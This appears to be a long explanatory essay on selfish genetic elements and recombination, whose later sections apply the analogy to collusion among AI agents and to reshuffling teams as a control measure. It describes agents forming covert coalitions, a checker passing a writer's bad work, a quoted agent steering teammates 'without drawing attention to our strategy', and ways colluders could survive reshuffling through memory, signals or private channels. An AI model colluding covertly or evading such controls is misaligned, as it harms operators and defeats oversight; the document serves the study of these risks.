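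Killing sperm can have little effect on a male carrier's fertility. Meade, Dinneen and colleagues (2018), in *Ejaculate sperm number compensation in stalk-eyed flies carrying a selfish meiotic drive element*, studied a driving X chromosome that persists at roughly 10–30% in a Malaysian fly. It destroys up to half of a male's sperm, yet after one mating, females had stored about 88 sperm from carriers and 90 from non-carriers. Harm to homozygotes can therefore matter more than lost sperm in such a species.

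But it does not explain why some drivers are so rare. A driver that enters 90% of a male's offspring and kills homozygotes should be in two-thirds of adults if it does no other harm, but the *t* haplotype is in at most about 30% of mice. The gap is wider for *SD-Mal*. With 98% transmission and lethal homozygotes, it should be in about 86% of flies, but it is in about 3%. At that frequency, only about one fertilised egg in 4,600 would have two copies, too few for their deaths to matter. Different *SD-Mal* chromosomes also tend to have different lethal mutations, so about 90% of non-identical pairs produce viable, fertile flies. Resistant targets, suppressors and harm to heterozygotes must account for most of its rarity. Some of the harm to heterozygotes may come from accumulated mutations, but Presgraves and colleagues note that this harm is hard to separate from the direct effects of drive.

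### How a little recombination helps a coalition last

The pairs of non-identical *SD-Mal* chromosomes also slow the decay. In a female with such a pair, the inversions match, so the chromosomes can cross over and produce a copy with fewer harmful mutations. The coalition survives the exchange because both chromosomes carry all of it. From the patterns of variation in their nine chromosomes, Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues inferred at least 15 such exchanges in about 16,400 generations, or roughly one every 1,100 generations.

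Gene conversion also copies short stretches of DNA from ordinary chromosomes into *SD-Mal*. The proportion of variants that change a protein is close to normal among those *SD-Mal* has in common with ordinary chromosomes, but much higher among those found only in *SD-Mal*. This suggests that gene conversion replaces some damaged DNA with working copies. It is less likely to remove transposable elements, which are usually longer than the stretches it copies.

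The driving X of *D. recens* has almost no way to recombine. Males have only one X, and inversions prevent crossing over in females with one driving copy. Only females with two driving copies could recombine them, and those females are sterile. Once every driving chromosome carried the sterility mutation, crossing over could no longer produce a version without it. Dyer and Jaenike describe the chromosome as being in the early stages of decay.

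The sex-ratio chromosome of *D. pseudoobscura* has persisted for much longer, perhaps because females with two copies are common and fertile enough for the copies to exchange genes. Fuller and colleagues found that it was more variable than they expected for a chromosome of its frequency. Not every supergene shrinks as it ages. *Ancient but dynamic* reports that the non-recombining version of an ant supergene controlling social organisation has expanded greatly, gaining many gene copies and transposable elements.

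The coalition can also survive the decay of one locked haplotype. Other versions of *Segregation Distorter* can replace the decayed one, so the basic killer-target pair can outlast any particular arrangement of inversions. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues cite two long-term studies in which one version replaced another in less than 30 years. In one of them, the total frequency of *Segregation Distorter* hardly changed.

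### The coalitions that failed

The drivers in this section are a biased sample, because researchers can study only coalitions that became common enough to find. If recombination eliminated most coalitions while they were rare, the survivors would be those with closely linked members or inversions. But the survivors might look much the same if few coalitions had ever failed, because an inversion would still benefit any driver that lost even 1% of its copies to crossing over each generation. Inversions are therefore evidence that recombination harms coalitions, but we can't infer from them how many coalitions it has stopped.

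An inversion is not proof of a selfish coalition. *In(1)Be*, an inversion of the X chromosome in *Drosophila melanogaster*, was suspected of drive, but *No evidence of sex-ratio meiotic drive* (An and Begun, 2026) measured the sex ratio of offspring in controlled crosses and found no sign of it. Even a real driver may have an inversion for some reason other than holding a coalition together. *Sexual antagonism and meiotic drive cause stable linkage disequilibrium* (Rydzewski, Lievano and colleagues, 2016) modelled drive together with alleles that help one sex and harm the other. In the model, selection favoured less recombination on the X even though those alleles need not contribute to drive.

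Conversely, a coalition doesn't need inversions if its members are close enough together. *Selective sweeps in a 2-locus model for sex-ratio meiotic drive* describes two regions, 150,000 letters apart, that both seem necessary for drive. Crossing over is frequent in that part of the chromosome, but the regions are still only 0.1 centimorgans apart.

One can estimate how often recombination fails by assuming that killers and their partners arise at random places. With one crossover per chromosome, the killer that destroys 80% of sensitive sperm, drives in one sex and reduces all its carriers' offspring by 20% needed a partner within an eighth of the chromosome's length. About 8% of pairs would be that close in a genome with three equal chromosomes, and 1% in a genome with 23. Recombination would then stop more than nine in ten coalitions of this strength. But new genes often arise as duplicates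 beside the original, as *Sd* did, so related genes may start out closer together than chance would put them. Recombination would then stop fewer coalitions.

Comparing chromosomes that recombine with chromosomes that do not would avoid this assumption. Presgraves and colleagues count more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* and only one on the other chromosomes, which hold most of the genes. We would expect this if recombination stopped most coalitions on the other chromosomes. However, drivers on sex chromosomes are also easier to detect, because they produce broods of mostly one sex, while a driver on another chromosome can go unnoticed unless it is near a visible marker. The X and Y also differ so much in sequence that a killer has more possible targets. For both reasons, we would expect to find more drivers on the sex chromosomes even if recombination had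 no effect.

Searching genome sequences for signs of past drive, as Presgraves and colleagues propose, should reduce the first bias. It would still mainly find drivers that had spread, because coalitions that disappeared while rare leave little trace. A more direct test would be to put the same killer at several distances from its resistant partner, release each pair at low frequency into caged populations, and record which pairs spread.

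## Selfish genes that need no linked partner

The first premise is that exploiting the rest of the genome often takes alleles at several loci acting together, but some very successful selfish genes are exceptions. In fission yeast, a single gene can both kill and provide resistance to the killing. Transposable elements copy themselves into new places in the genome, and a copy loses nothing when recombination separates it from the others. Sex helps both kinds spread by bringing them into genomes that lack them.

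### A poison and an antidote from one gene

Fission yeast (*Schizosaccharomyces pombe*) normally has one copy of each of its three chromosomes. When food runs out, two cells can fuse into one, which goes through meiosis and forms four spores, the yeast's gametes. Bravo Núñez, Sabbarini and colleagues (2020), in *Atypical meiosis can be adaptive in outcrossed Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, studied a family of killer genes called *wtf*. Natural strains have between 4 and 14 that probably drive, nearly all on chromosome 3. Each encodes a poison and an antidote, both proteins, on largely the same stretch of DNA. The poison reaches all four spores, but only the spores with the gene make the antidote. If only one of the two fused cells had the gene, the spores without it die.

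A crossover can separate *Segregation Distorter*'s killer from its resistant partner, but it has almost no room to separate a *wtf* poison from its antidote, so r in the earlier formula is effectively 0. A perfect killer of this kind spreads if it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than half, provided that surviving spores take the place of dead ones. Mutation can still separate the two functions. Bravo Núñez and colleagues tested altered *wtf* genes that make only the poison, and cells carrying two different poison-only genes produced very few living spores.

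A single-gene killer also doesn't need an inversion, so it avoids the damage that builds up in supergenes. This may partly explain why the *wtf* family has lasted so long. The Stowers Institute, where some of this research took place, reports that these genes have persisted for over 100 million years, ten times as long as any other known meiotic driver.

The linked toxin and antidote genes mentioned earlier fall between these two designs. *A Vertebrate Toxin-Antidote System That Sabotages Mouse Embryogenesis* reports a toxin–antidote system in mice. The first premise holds for such pairs, but if the two genes are neighbours, recombination protects against them little better than it does against a single gene.

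### Which recombinants survive

A *wtf* driver needs no partner, but other drivers can affect how well it does. The antidote of one *wtf* gene generally does not neutralise the poison of another with a different sequence. Suppose a cell has two such drivers, A and B, each on only one copy of the chromosome. Their loci have r = 0.2, and each driver kills every spore that lacks it.

| Spore inherits | A and B on the same copy | A and B on opposite copies | Outcome |
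|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 10% | Survives |
| A only | 10% | 40% | B's poison kills it |
| B only | 10% | 40% | A's poison kills it |
| Neither | 40% | 10% | Both poisons kill it |

All the surviving spores have both drivers. If the drivers started on the same copy, no survivor is a recombinant, and a geneticist who counted only living spores would estimate r as 0. If they started on opposite copies, every survivor is a recombinant and the estimate would be 1, although crossing over was equally frequent in both cases.

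Real *wtf* genes kill less reliably, but Bravo Núñez and colleagues observed effects of this kind. They inserted different drivers at two loci on chromosome 3, giving each copy of the chromosome two drivers that the other lacked. The loci were more than 75 centimorgans apart in a strain without these drivers, but with them, the distance measured from surviving spores fell to 44. The researchers suggest the distance fell because two of the strongest drivers were on the same copy, so a crossover between them left a spore exposed to at least one.

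In a second experiment, the cells had two drivers on one copy of chromosome 3 and up to six on the other. The same two loci appeared to be 43 centimorgans apart. After the researchers deleted the two drivers from the first copy, the apparent distance dropped to 11 centimorgans. Spores that inherited the other copy whole were now safe, while recombinants lacked some of its drivers and probably died.

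Drivers that can each spread alone therefore still benefit from linkage. In the table, where B is on the same copy as A, only 40% of spores carry A and survive. Without B, 50% would. Tighter linkage would recover the difference. In *Genome rearrangements and pervasive meiotic drive cause hybrid infertility in fission yeast* (2014), Zanders, Eickbush and colleagues found at least three drivers in a close relative of the standard laboratory strain, one on each chromosome. Two of these drivers had become linked when their chromosomes exchanged segments, but recombination would not have stopped either one, because each carries its own antidote.

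Competing drivers also favour spores with too many chromosomes. A spore that receives both copies of chromosome 3 by mistake has all the antidotes. In the first experiment, 63% of living spores had markers from both copies, against 4% in the comparison strain, and fertility was 20 times lower. The number of such spores per parent cell had not risen, so the drivers had evidently increased the percentage by killing normal spores rather than by causing more mistakes.

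This complicates the fourth premise, that selection on the rest of the genome favours more recombination. Crossovers help chromosomes to separate correctly, but correct separation is less of an advantage when normal spores die. Bravo Núñez and colleagues found that competing drivers make mutations that disrupt meiosis less harmful, and can even make them beneficial. Some natural strains produce many abnormal spores, but the researchers could not tell whether drivers had caused this or only benefited from it.

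### Copies in many places

Transposable elements spread differently, by two mechanisms that Ågren and Clark (2018) describe in *Selfish genetic elements*. Some elements cut themselves out of one place in the genome and insert themselves in another. Others, called retrotransposons, make an RNA copy, which the cell's machinery and the element's own proteins turn back into DNA at a new site. Many insertions do little harm, but some disrupt important genes. Transposable elements make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants.

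Recombination separates a killer from its partner, but it puts an element with scattered copies into more gametes. If a parent has two copies of the element on one chromosome and none on the other, the share of gametes with at least one copy is (1+r)/2, which rises with r. For a killer and its resistant allele, the share that receives both, before any killing, is (1−r)/2, which falls as r rises. The average number of element copies per gamete stays the same, but more offspring become carriers, and the element can multiply again in each of them.

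### Sex as a means of spreading

In *Selfish DNA*, Hickey (1982) used a population model to show that a transposable element can spread even if it seriously harms its host. The subtitle calls such DNA "a sexually-transmitted nuclear parasite". A simple calculation shows why the element's spread depends on the host reproducing sexually.

In a sexual population of constant size, each parent has two offspring on average. If a rare element is in a share g of a carrier's gametes and carriers have a fraction h fewer offspring, the number of carriers changes by a factor of 2g(1−h) each generation. An element that gets into all gametes therefore spreads if h is below 1/2. One that keeps two unlinked copies in every carrier has g = 3/4 and spreads if h is below 1/3. An ordinary allele has g = 1/2 and declines if h is above zero.

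In an asexual population of constant size, each parent has one offspring on average, so the number of carriers is multiplied by 1−h each generation. The element may fill its host's genome with copies, but every copy stays in the same line of descent. Lineages without the element have more offspring and replace those that carry it. Sex lets copies of the element enter other genomes before the element ruins the one it is in.

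Hickey also pointed out that a transposable gene that made its host reproduce sexually would promote its own spread, and speculated that some genes controlling sex began this way. This reverses Haig and Grafen's explanation, in which selfish genes are a reason for the rest of the genome to recombine. The model shows that a selfish gene can benefit from the process that is supposed to restrain it, but not that sex originated this way.

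Yeast experiments support the claim that outcrossing, or mating between different lineages, helps selfish genes. Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, followed the baker's yeast gene *VDE*. This gene causes the cell to cut chromosomes that lack it, and the cell then copies *VDE* into the gap as it repairs the cut. The gene's frequency rose from 0.21 to 0.55 in four generations in six outcrossed populations, but did not change in six inbred ones. Both sets went through meiosis, so the difference came from the cells' mating partners.

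In their best-fitting model, 82% of individuals came from outcrossing and *VDE* entered 74% of the spores of heterozygotes. At those rates, *VDE* would rise from a frequency of 0.21 to about 0.54 after four generations, close to what the team observed.

Harrison, MacLean and colleagues, in *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast*, studied a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that copies itself outside the chromosomes. The number of copies per cell rose by about 13 after 22 rounds of sex, but fell by about five in asexual populations. Mitochondria that could no longer respire also spread quickly in sexual populations but not in asexual ones. Crossing over between chromosomes cannot explain these results, because neither the plasmid nor the mitochondria are on a chromosome.

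### The disputed transposon experiment

The evidence for transposable elements is weaker. In *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations* (2019), Bast, Jaron and colleagues analysed DNA from four asexual yeast populations and four that had sex every 90 generations. They reported that over 1,000 generations the number of full-length elements stayed constant in the sexual populations but fell from about 50 to 41 in the asexual ones. They concluded that sex is "at the root" of these elements' success.

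*Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) attributed the decline to poor data. Detecting an element reliably required sequencing each part of the genome about 20 times on average. Many samples had less coverage than this, and coverage was lower in the asexual populations and worsened over time. When Chen and Zhang removed the unreliable samples, the decline disappeared. In 40 other asexual populations, they found an average of 452.5 elements, including inactive remnants, both at the start and after 1,000 generations.

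Their measurements of how often elements move give another reason to doubt the decline. They estimated that a full-length element makes a new copy about 1.3 times per million generations and is removed about 0.9 times per million. A genome with 50 of them would gain one roughly every 16,000 generations and lose one every 22,000. To fall from 50 to 41 in 1,000 generations, it would have to lose them about 200 times as fast. Bast and colleagues had proposed that mutations speeding up removal spread in the asexual populations. But in Chen and Zhang's simulations, such a mutation had little effect within 1,000 generations if it started as a single copy.

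The corrected result does not refute Hickey, because at these rates an experiment of 1,000 generations could hardly show a difference, and even the sexual populations had sex only about ten times. Chen and Zhang conclude that the overall influence of sex on yeast transposons remains unclear and suggest experiments with much more frequent sex. Comparisons between wild species are also inconclusive. Some asexual lineages have few active elements and others have as many as their sexual relatives, but any that died out because of their elements are missing from the comparison.

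### Outcrossing, segregation and crossing over

Theory does not give a single prediction about sex and selfish genes because sex combines outcrossing, segregation and crossing over, which have different effects.

| | Killer with a separate partner | Single-gene killer | Transposable element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcrossing | Supplies rivals to kill | Supplies rivals to kill | Supplies new genomes to enter |
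| Segregation | Puts rivals in separate gametes | Puts rivals in separate gametes | Produces some gametes without a given copy |
| Crossing over | Separates the partners | Has little direct effect | Spreads copies among gametes and helps selection remove them |

Even limited outcrossing may be enough for a driver to spread. Fission yeast often mates within its own lineage, where both cells usually have the same drivers, so no spores die. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* reports that the observed amount of inbreeding can slow the spread of a *wtf* driver but not stop it, if the driver doesn't reduce fitness in other ways.

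Crossing over can also work against transposable elements. It produces some chromosomes with unusually many copies and some with unusually few, and natural selection can then remove those with the most. In Bast and colleagues' simulations with fixed rates of copying and removal, sexual populations lost elements faster than asexual ones for this reason. *Using asexual vertebrates to study genome evolution and animal physiology* notes that transposable elements tend to accumulate in regions that do not recombine, as they have in the *SD-Mal* inversions.

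But recombination can weaken a defence. In the same simulations, an allele that made genomes remove elements faster spread more easily without sex, because it stayed in the genomes it had cleaned. With sex, recombination kept moving it into genomes that still had many elements. Asexual genomes might therefore be worse at removing copies by selection but better at evolving ways to disable them. According to Nuzhdin and Petrov, who study transposons in clonal organisms, elements that evolved in sexual hosts can be so active that a switch to clonal reproduction should generally end in extinction, although it may bring short-term benefits.

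### Travelling together and being copies

Cosmides and Tooby (1981), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, proposed dividing a genome into coreplicons, sets of genes that replicate together and whose fitness is maximised in the same way. Mitochondrial genes, which most species inherit only from the mother, belong to a different coreplicon from the nuclear genes on the ordinary chromosomes. A mutation in a plant's mitochondria that stops pollen production does not harm the mitochondrial genes, because pollen does not transmit them, but it deprives the nuclear genes of one of their two routes into the next generation.

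Genes in the same set can still conflict, as a killer does with the alleles it displaces, so Gardner and Ubeda (2017) consider the definition too restrictive. For each gene, they add up an action's effects on the reproduction of every individual affected, weighting each effect by how likely that individual is to have copies of the gene. Two genes conflict if the same action raises this total for one and lowers it for the other.

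By this measure, a killer and its resistant partner have a common interest only because they are inherited together, and free recombination removes it. Two copies of a transposable element count as relatives even on different chromosomes, because one descends from the other or both descend from a third. Recombination changes which copies are together, but they remain copies of the same element. Similarly, reshuffling AI agents that are copies of one model would change which agents are together, but they would still be copies of that model.

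Genes can also favour the same behaviour because they follow the same rules of inheritance. A male gets his X chromosome from his mother, so in Gardner and Ubeda's example a gene on it has a relatedness of 1/2 to his maternal half-siblings, compared with 1/4 for a gene on an ordinary chromosome. All his X-linked genes therefore favour greater sacrifices for these siblings than his genes on ordinary chromosomes do. Crossing over in females exchanges genes between X chromosomes but leaves this relatedness at 1/2.

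Copies of a selfish gene don't necessarily have the same interests. A variant that transposes faster leaves more copies than its relatives do, even if it harms the host they all depend on. Copies also diverge as mutations accumulate. Suppose a yeast cell has identical *wtf* drivers at two unlinked loci, each on only one copy of its chromosome. If one dose of antidote is enough, the three-quarters of spores that inherit at least one driver survive. If the drivers have diverged so that neither's antidote works on the other's poison, only the quarter that inherit both survive. Bravo Núñez and colleagues note that a mismatch of two amino acids can make an antidote fail.

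## What it would mean to reshuffle AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. Agents increasingly work in teams, where one might write code, another check it and a third hand out the tasks. If a checker always passes a writer's bad work and both score well, the two gain while harming the people they work for, much as a killer allele and its resistant partner gain while harming the genome. Frequently changing which agents work together might prevent such partnerships, but only if something like the four premises holds for agents.

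### Roles, agents and teams

Among AI agents, the closest analogue of a locus is a role that some agent has to fill, and the closest analogue of an allele is the agent that fills it, meaning a particular model with its instructions and memory.

| Genome | Group of agents |
|---|---|
| Locus | Role in a team |
| Allele | Agent that fills the role |
| Haplotype | A team's complete line-up |
| Recombination fraction (r) | Chance that two teammates are on different teams in the next round |
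| Entering the same gamete | Sharing a reward, or surviving together when an operator decides which agents to keep |
| Recombination modifier | The designer's rule for assigning agents |

Suppose 100 agents work in 20 teams of five, and the designer redraws all the teams at random every round. An agent has four teammates among the 99 others, so two teammates stay together with probability 4/99, or about 4%, and r is about 96%. Genes never reach a rate this high, because even free recombination only halves an association each generation, whereas a complete redraw removes it at once.

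Shared fate is harder to apply to AI agents. Alleles gain in only one way, by leaving more copies in later generations. An agent might gain a reward during training or a better score on a task. It might also gain survival, if an operator copies the teams that do well and retires the rest. That case is closest to meiotic drive, because two agents that inflated their team's score would be copied together.

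Reshuffling could mean changing agents' partners, roles or team membership, and these have different effects. Suppose one agent submits bad work and another approves it. If each of 20 workers sends its output to one of 20 checkers at random, every agent keeps its role, but these two are paired in only 5% of rounds. If the two belong to a fixed team of five, and the designer randomly picks one worker and one checker from the team each round, the two fill both roles in 10% of rounds. Redrawing the teams as well as the roles lowers this to 0.4%.

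### A bloc inside a cooperative team

The first premise is that several members of a group often have to act together to exploit the rest. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in teams of agents that are supposed to share one objective. In one of their settings, agents discuss who should do which software task, and then each claims one. The team scores more for finishing many important tasks efficiently and less if two agents claim the same task. A coalition is two or more agents that coordinate to steer the team away from this objective.

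Some agents had instructions to favour their coalition and to use persuasion. In one exchange, an agent privately suggested to its partner that they nudge the others towards minor tasks so that nobody would compete for the main one, "without drawing attention to our strategy". The partner then publicly advised a teammate to take a small review task, supposedly to avoid overcommitting.

The researchers also tested 19 models without any such instruction, by opening a private channel between two agents chosen at random. Another language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. But the pair did not reliably do better than its teammates. Its advantage over them rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance, compared with 15 when the agents had instructions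 to maximise their joint reward. One small model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a gain in a larger test, but the researchers had picked it because its earlier result was high.

A coalition's success depended heavily on its members' roles. In a hospital setting, most agents ran single departments and one, the provisioner, moved scarce supplies around. Coalitions that tried to gain covertly did well if they included the provisioner. Their members' regret, or how far they fell short of their best available choices, was 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for coalitions of departments alone. Rotating the provisioner's role would stop any one bloc from keeping it, but would also give every bloc a turn. Nakamura and colleagues instead recommend stricter access controls or independent checks on such powerful agents.

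Their experiments don't test reshuffling, because each one ends after a single joint decision. They do show that agents can form a coalition without a shared history if they start with the same instructions. Separating two such agents achieves little if their new teammates have those instructions too. A private channel that stayed open after the designer separated the agents would hold the coalition together, as an inversion does for a coalition of genes.

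### The proposal to shuffle

Firms collude more easily when a few of them deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, can punish any that cheat, and rarely face newcomers. Idowu and colleagues therefore propose that platforms move AI agents between groups at random, keep adding new ones and retire those that perform badly. They argue that collusion needs stability, which constant turnover removes, and that outsiders who have not learned the collusive strategy can disrupt it.

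Their example of an outsider is Free Mobile, a French mobile operator. Until 2012 France's three networks avoided offering cheap plans, which would have drawn customers away from their own expensive ones. Free Mobile then entered the market as the fourth network, and the other three responded by launching low-cost brands.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so the agents cannot form stable partnerships. The researchers would also rotate the overseers, as public agencies rotate staff who might otherwise adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate. Another suggestion is to mix agents built on different models, since copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating.

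They tested none of these measures and call their analysis primarily conceptual. They expect agents to find unintended channels, such as the timing or order of their actions, and they warn that limiting contact also hinders legitimate cooperation. Two of their ideas conflict. Penalties for collusion require stable identities, because an agent that an operator can easily reset or copy can escape its record, but changing pseudonyms deliberately hide identity. A platform could resolve this by showing agents only each other's changing pseudonyms while keeping a permanent record of which agent is behind each one.

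### A pair that keeps meeting

Game theory gives a more exact version of the argument about repeated dealings. Suppose two agents collude, and either could gain an amount G by cheating the other once. The victim would then refuse to collude with the cheat ever again, which costs the cheat L in every later round. If an agent values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, called the discount factor, its total loss is L(δ + δ² + δ³ + ...), or Lδ/(1−δ). Each agent therefore keeps to the agreement if

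G ≤ L × δ/(1−δ),

a condition that Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives for repeated games in general.

With δ = 0.95, δ/(1−δ) is 19, so a pair that always meets can sustain collusion even if the gain from cheating is 19 times the loss from each punished round. If the pair meets in only a fraction of rounds, the expected punishment shrinks by that fraction. In random teams of five among 100 agents, a given pair meets in 4/99 of rounds, which lowers the limit from 19 to about 0.77. Collusion then survives only if the gain from cheating is less than about three-quarters of the loss from one punished round. The maximum recombination rate between genes, r = 1/2, would lower the limit only to 9.5.

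Like recombination, reshuffling can stop weak coalitions, but strong ones can survive it. More patient agents can still collude, and random teams at δ = 0.998 would allow about as much collusion as a permanent pair at δ = 0.95. Nobody knows what value of δ to use for language-model agents in practice, since it depends on how far ahead they plan and how long they expect to keep working.

Reshuffling may also prevent collusion from forming. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes two language-model agents that set prices with δ = 0.95 and took an average of 195 rounds to settle at about $1.80. In random teams of five, a given pair would need about 4,800 rounds to meet 195 times. This delay matters only if agents must learn to collude separately with each partner.

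The formula also assumes that colluders are tempted to cheat each other. If both want the same outcome, neither needs the threat of punishment to cooperate, and the limit doesn't apply. Punishment also may not explain all collusion. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that keeping the same partner raised prices even when neither agent could see a price cut and so punish it.

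### Punishment by strangers

In the cases so far, only the victim of a defection punishes it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation among changing partners even if each member knows only what happened in its own encounters. In Kandori's model, players meet in random pairs and cannot recognise one another. Each player cooperates until somebody defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the original defector. In collusion, "cooperating" means keeping to the collusive agreement.

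If one of 100 agents who meet in pairs keeps defecting, the number infected roughly doubles each round, so that about half are infected after six rounds and nearly all after nine. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to each agent, mutual defection is worth 0, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 1 + g. With δ = 0.95, defecting for good leaves an agent worse off if g is below about 2.6. If only the victim punished, and could recognise the culprit when they next met, the limit would be 0.19, because a given pair meets only once in 99 rounds on average. For a permanent pair it would be 19. Punishment by strangers therefore restores part of the deterrent that reshuffling removes. A bigger population doesn't help the designer much, because, as Wolitzky notes, the time an infection needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population.

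*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains two weaknesses of Kandori's scheme. A player whose partner has just defected may prefer to keep cooperating, because punishing others speeds up the collapse of cooperation. And a single defection, even an accidental one, eventually ends all cooperation. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) addresses both by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random signal sometimes ends the punishment, and all players return to cooperating. This makes players willing to punish and lets cooperation recover from small mistakes. Sufficiently patient players don't need the signal.

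Both schemes depend on nearly everyone taking part. Ellison observed that one "crazy" player who always defected would make contagious punishment fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) generalised this in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. If each player has some fixed chance of being an unconditional defector, rational players in a large anonymous population almost always defect too, however patient they are. A player who switches to permanent defection loses little, because the others already expect some defectors and the switch hardly changes what they see.

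This helps a designer, because to colluders, honest agents are unconditional defectors. If 90 of 100 agents are honest and the colluders cannot tell which ones, a colluder in a random team meets an honest agent almost every round, and contagious punishment would end the collusion immediately.

But the protection depends on anonymity. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) also allowed for a few players who never change their behaviour, and found that cooperation can survive if each player sees a few of its partner's past actions. Wolitzky concludes that realistic communities need punishments aimed at individuals, which require a lot of information and communication. AI agents that can read each other's logs or exchange messages might have plenty of both.

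### Ten misaligned agents among a hundred

Suppose that ten of the 100 agents are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their operators did not intend, and that all ten would work together given the chance. If teams of five are drawn at random, each team has a 7.7% chance of containing two or more misaligned members and a 0.66% chance of having a misaligned majority. If the ten were instead grouped together, they would fill two teams.

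But random teams also spread the ten misaligned agents more widely. On average, about eight of the 20 teams have at least one. Because each round draws 20 teams, one of them also ends up with a misaligned majority about once every eight rounds. The table shows how these averages change with the number of misaligned agents.

| Misaligned agents | Teams they fill if they sit together | Random teams with a misaligned majority | Random teams with at least one |
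|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| 30 | 6 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| 40 | 8 | 6.3 | 18.5 |

Whether mixing helps depends on how many agents it takes to do harm. If a team acts by majority vote, mixing protects well when few agents are misaligned, but less well as their share of the population approaches half. If one agent can do harm without a partner, as a *wtf* gene can and an agent in the provisioner's role might, mixing exposes about eight teams instead of two.

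Redrawing the teams every round shortens each capture, but it does not lower the average number of captured teams below what one random draw would give. If the designer draws the teams once and keeps them, there is a 13% chance that some team has a misaligned majority, which would then be permanent. If the designer redraws them every round, a misaligned majority will almost certainly arise eventually (the chance is about 94% within 20 rounds), but the same three agents have only about a 1 in 800 chance of being together again in the next round. Repeated reshuffling therefore helps against harm that takes several rounds of joint work. If one round is enough, for instance to approve dangerous code, a single draw is safer.

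The ten misaligned agents could also enforce an agreement among themselves if they recognised one another. In random teams, each has at least one misaligned teammate in 32% of rounds. If all ten learned of a betrayal at once and the others then refused to collude with the traitor, the agreement would hold as long as the gain from cheating was less than about 6 times the loss per punished round. When only the victim punished, the limit was 0.77 times that loss.

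### Memory, copies and the designer

The second premise, that partners share an interest only while they are together, is the most likely to fail for agents. An agent may remember a former partner, whereas an allele keeps no trace of one after recombination separates them. The evidence on whether collusion survives separation is mixed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes collusion among simple pricing programs as "a convention a pair *keeps*", which fails with a new partner. But *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that language-model agents often kept breaking a rule after a newcomer replaced their accomplice.

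Agents might also find each other again. Renaming them would not prevent this if they could recognise a former partner by its style or an agreed signal, much as *Segregation Distorter* recognises its target. Copies of one model with the same misaligned goal don't need a particular partner, because they can collude with any other copy. Fresh copies of that model would not be outsiders in the sense Idowu and colleagues intend.

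The fourth premise concerns why reshuffling would happen. Selection against a weak driver could take more than 100,000 generations to raise recombination, but a designer can raise r from 0 to 96% in one step, before any collusion has appeared and whether or not the honest agents benefit. The designer also has to accept the drawbacks, including the loss of useful teamwork, and prevent agents from influencing the draw. If agents could request teammates, or if the system kept successful teams together, colluders could restore the linkage between them.

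Reshuffling also requires someone who can assign the agents' partners. Arslan and colleagues point out that an online marketplace can decide which pricing agents compete with each other, but nobody can rematch two firms that are rivals because of their location.

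## Collusion that belongs to a pair of agents

If a selfish coalition gains only while its members are together, separating them should end it. Collusion among simple pricing programs often fits this description. Two programs that learn to set prices against each other tend to settle on prices well above the competitive level, and most of the excess disappears when each is paired with a new rival. Whether it returns depends on whether the programs keep learning, what information they receive and how much time they have.

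### A market with two learning sellers

Most of this research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If both charge about 1.47, neither could earn more that round by changing only its own price. This is the competitive level. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly level. The profit scale runs between the two:

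(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

Each firm sets its price by Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged:

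new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate, typically 0.15, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.30 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.89), or about 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random. These random choices become rarer over time and eventually almost stop.

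The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, yet their profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9 on the scale. Learning took about 850,000 rounds at a middling setting. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish cheating.

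### When colluders meet strangers

Calvano and colleagues also matched programs that had finished learning with new partners. Average profits fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which they took as confirmation that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". But the programs kept updating their tables, and profits rose again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. Profits settled somewhat below the old level, but returned to it fully if the programs also resumed their random experiments.

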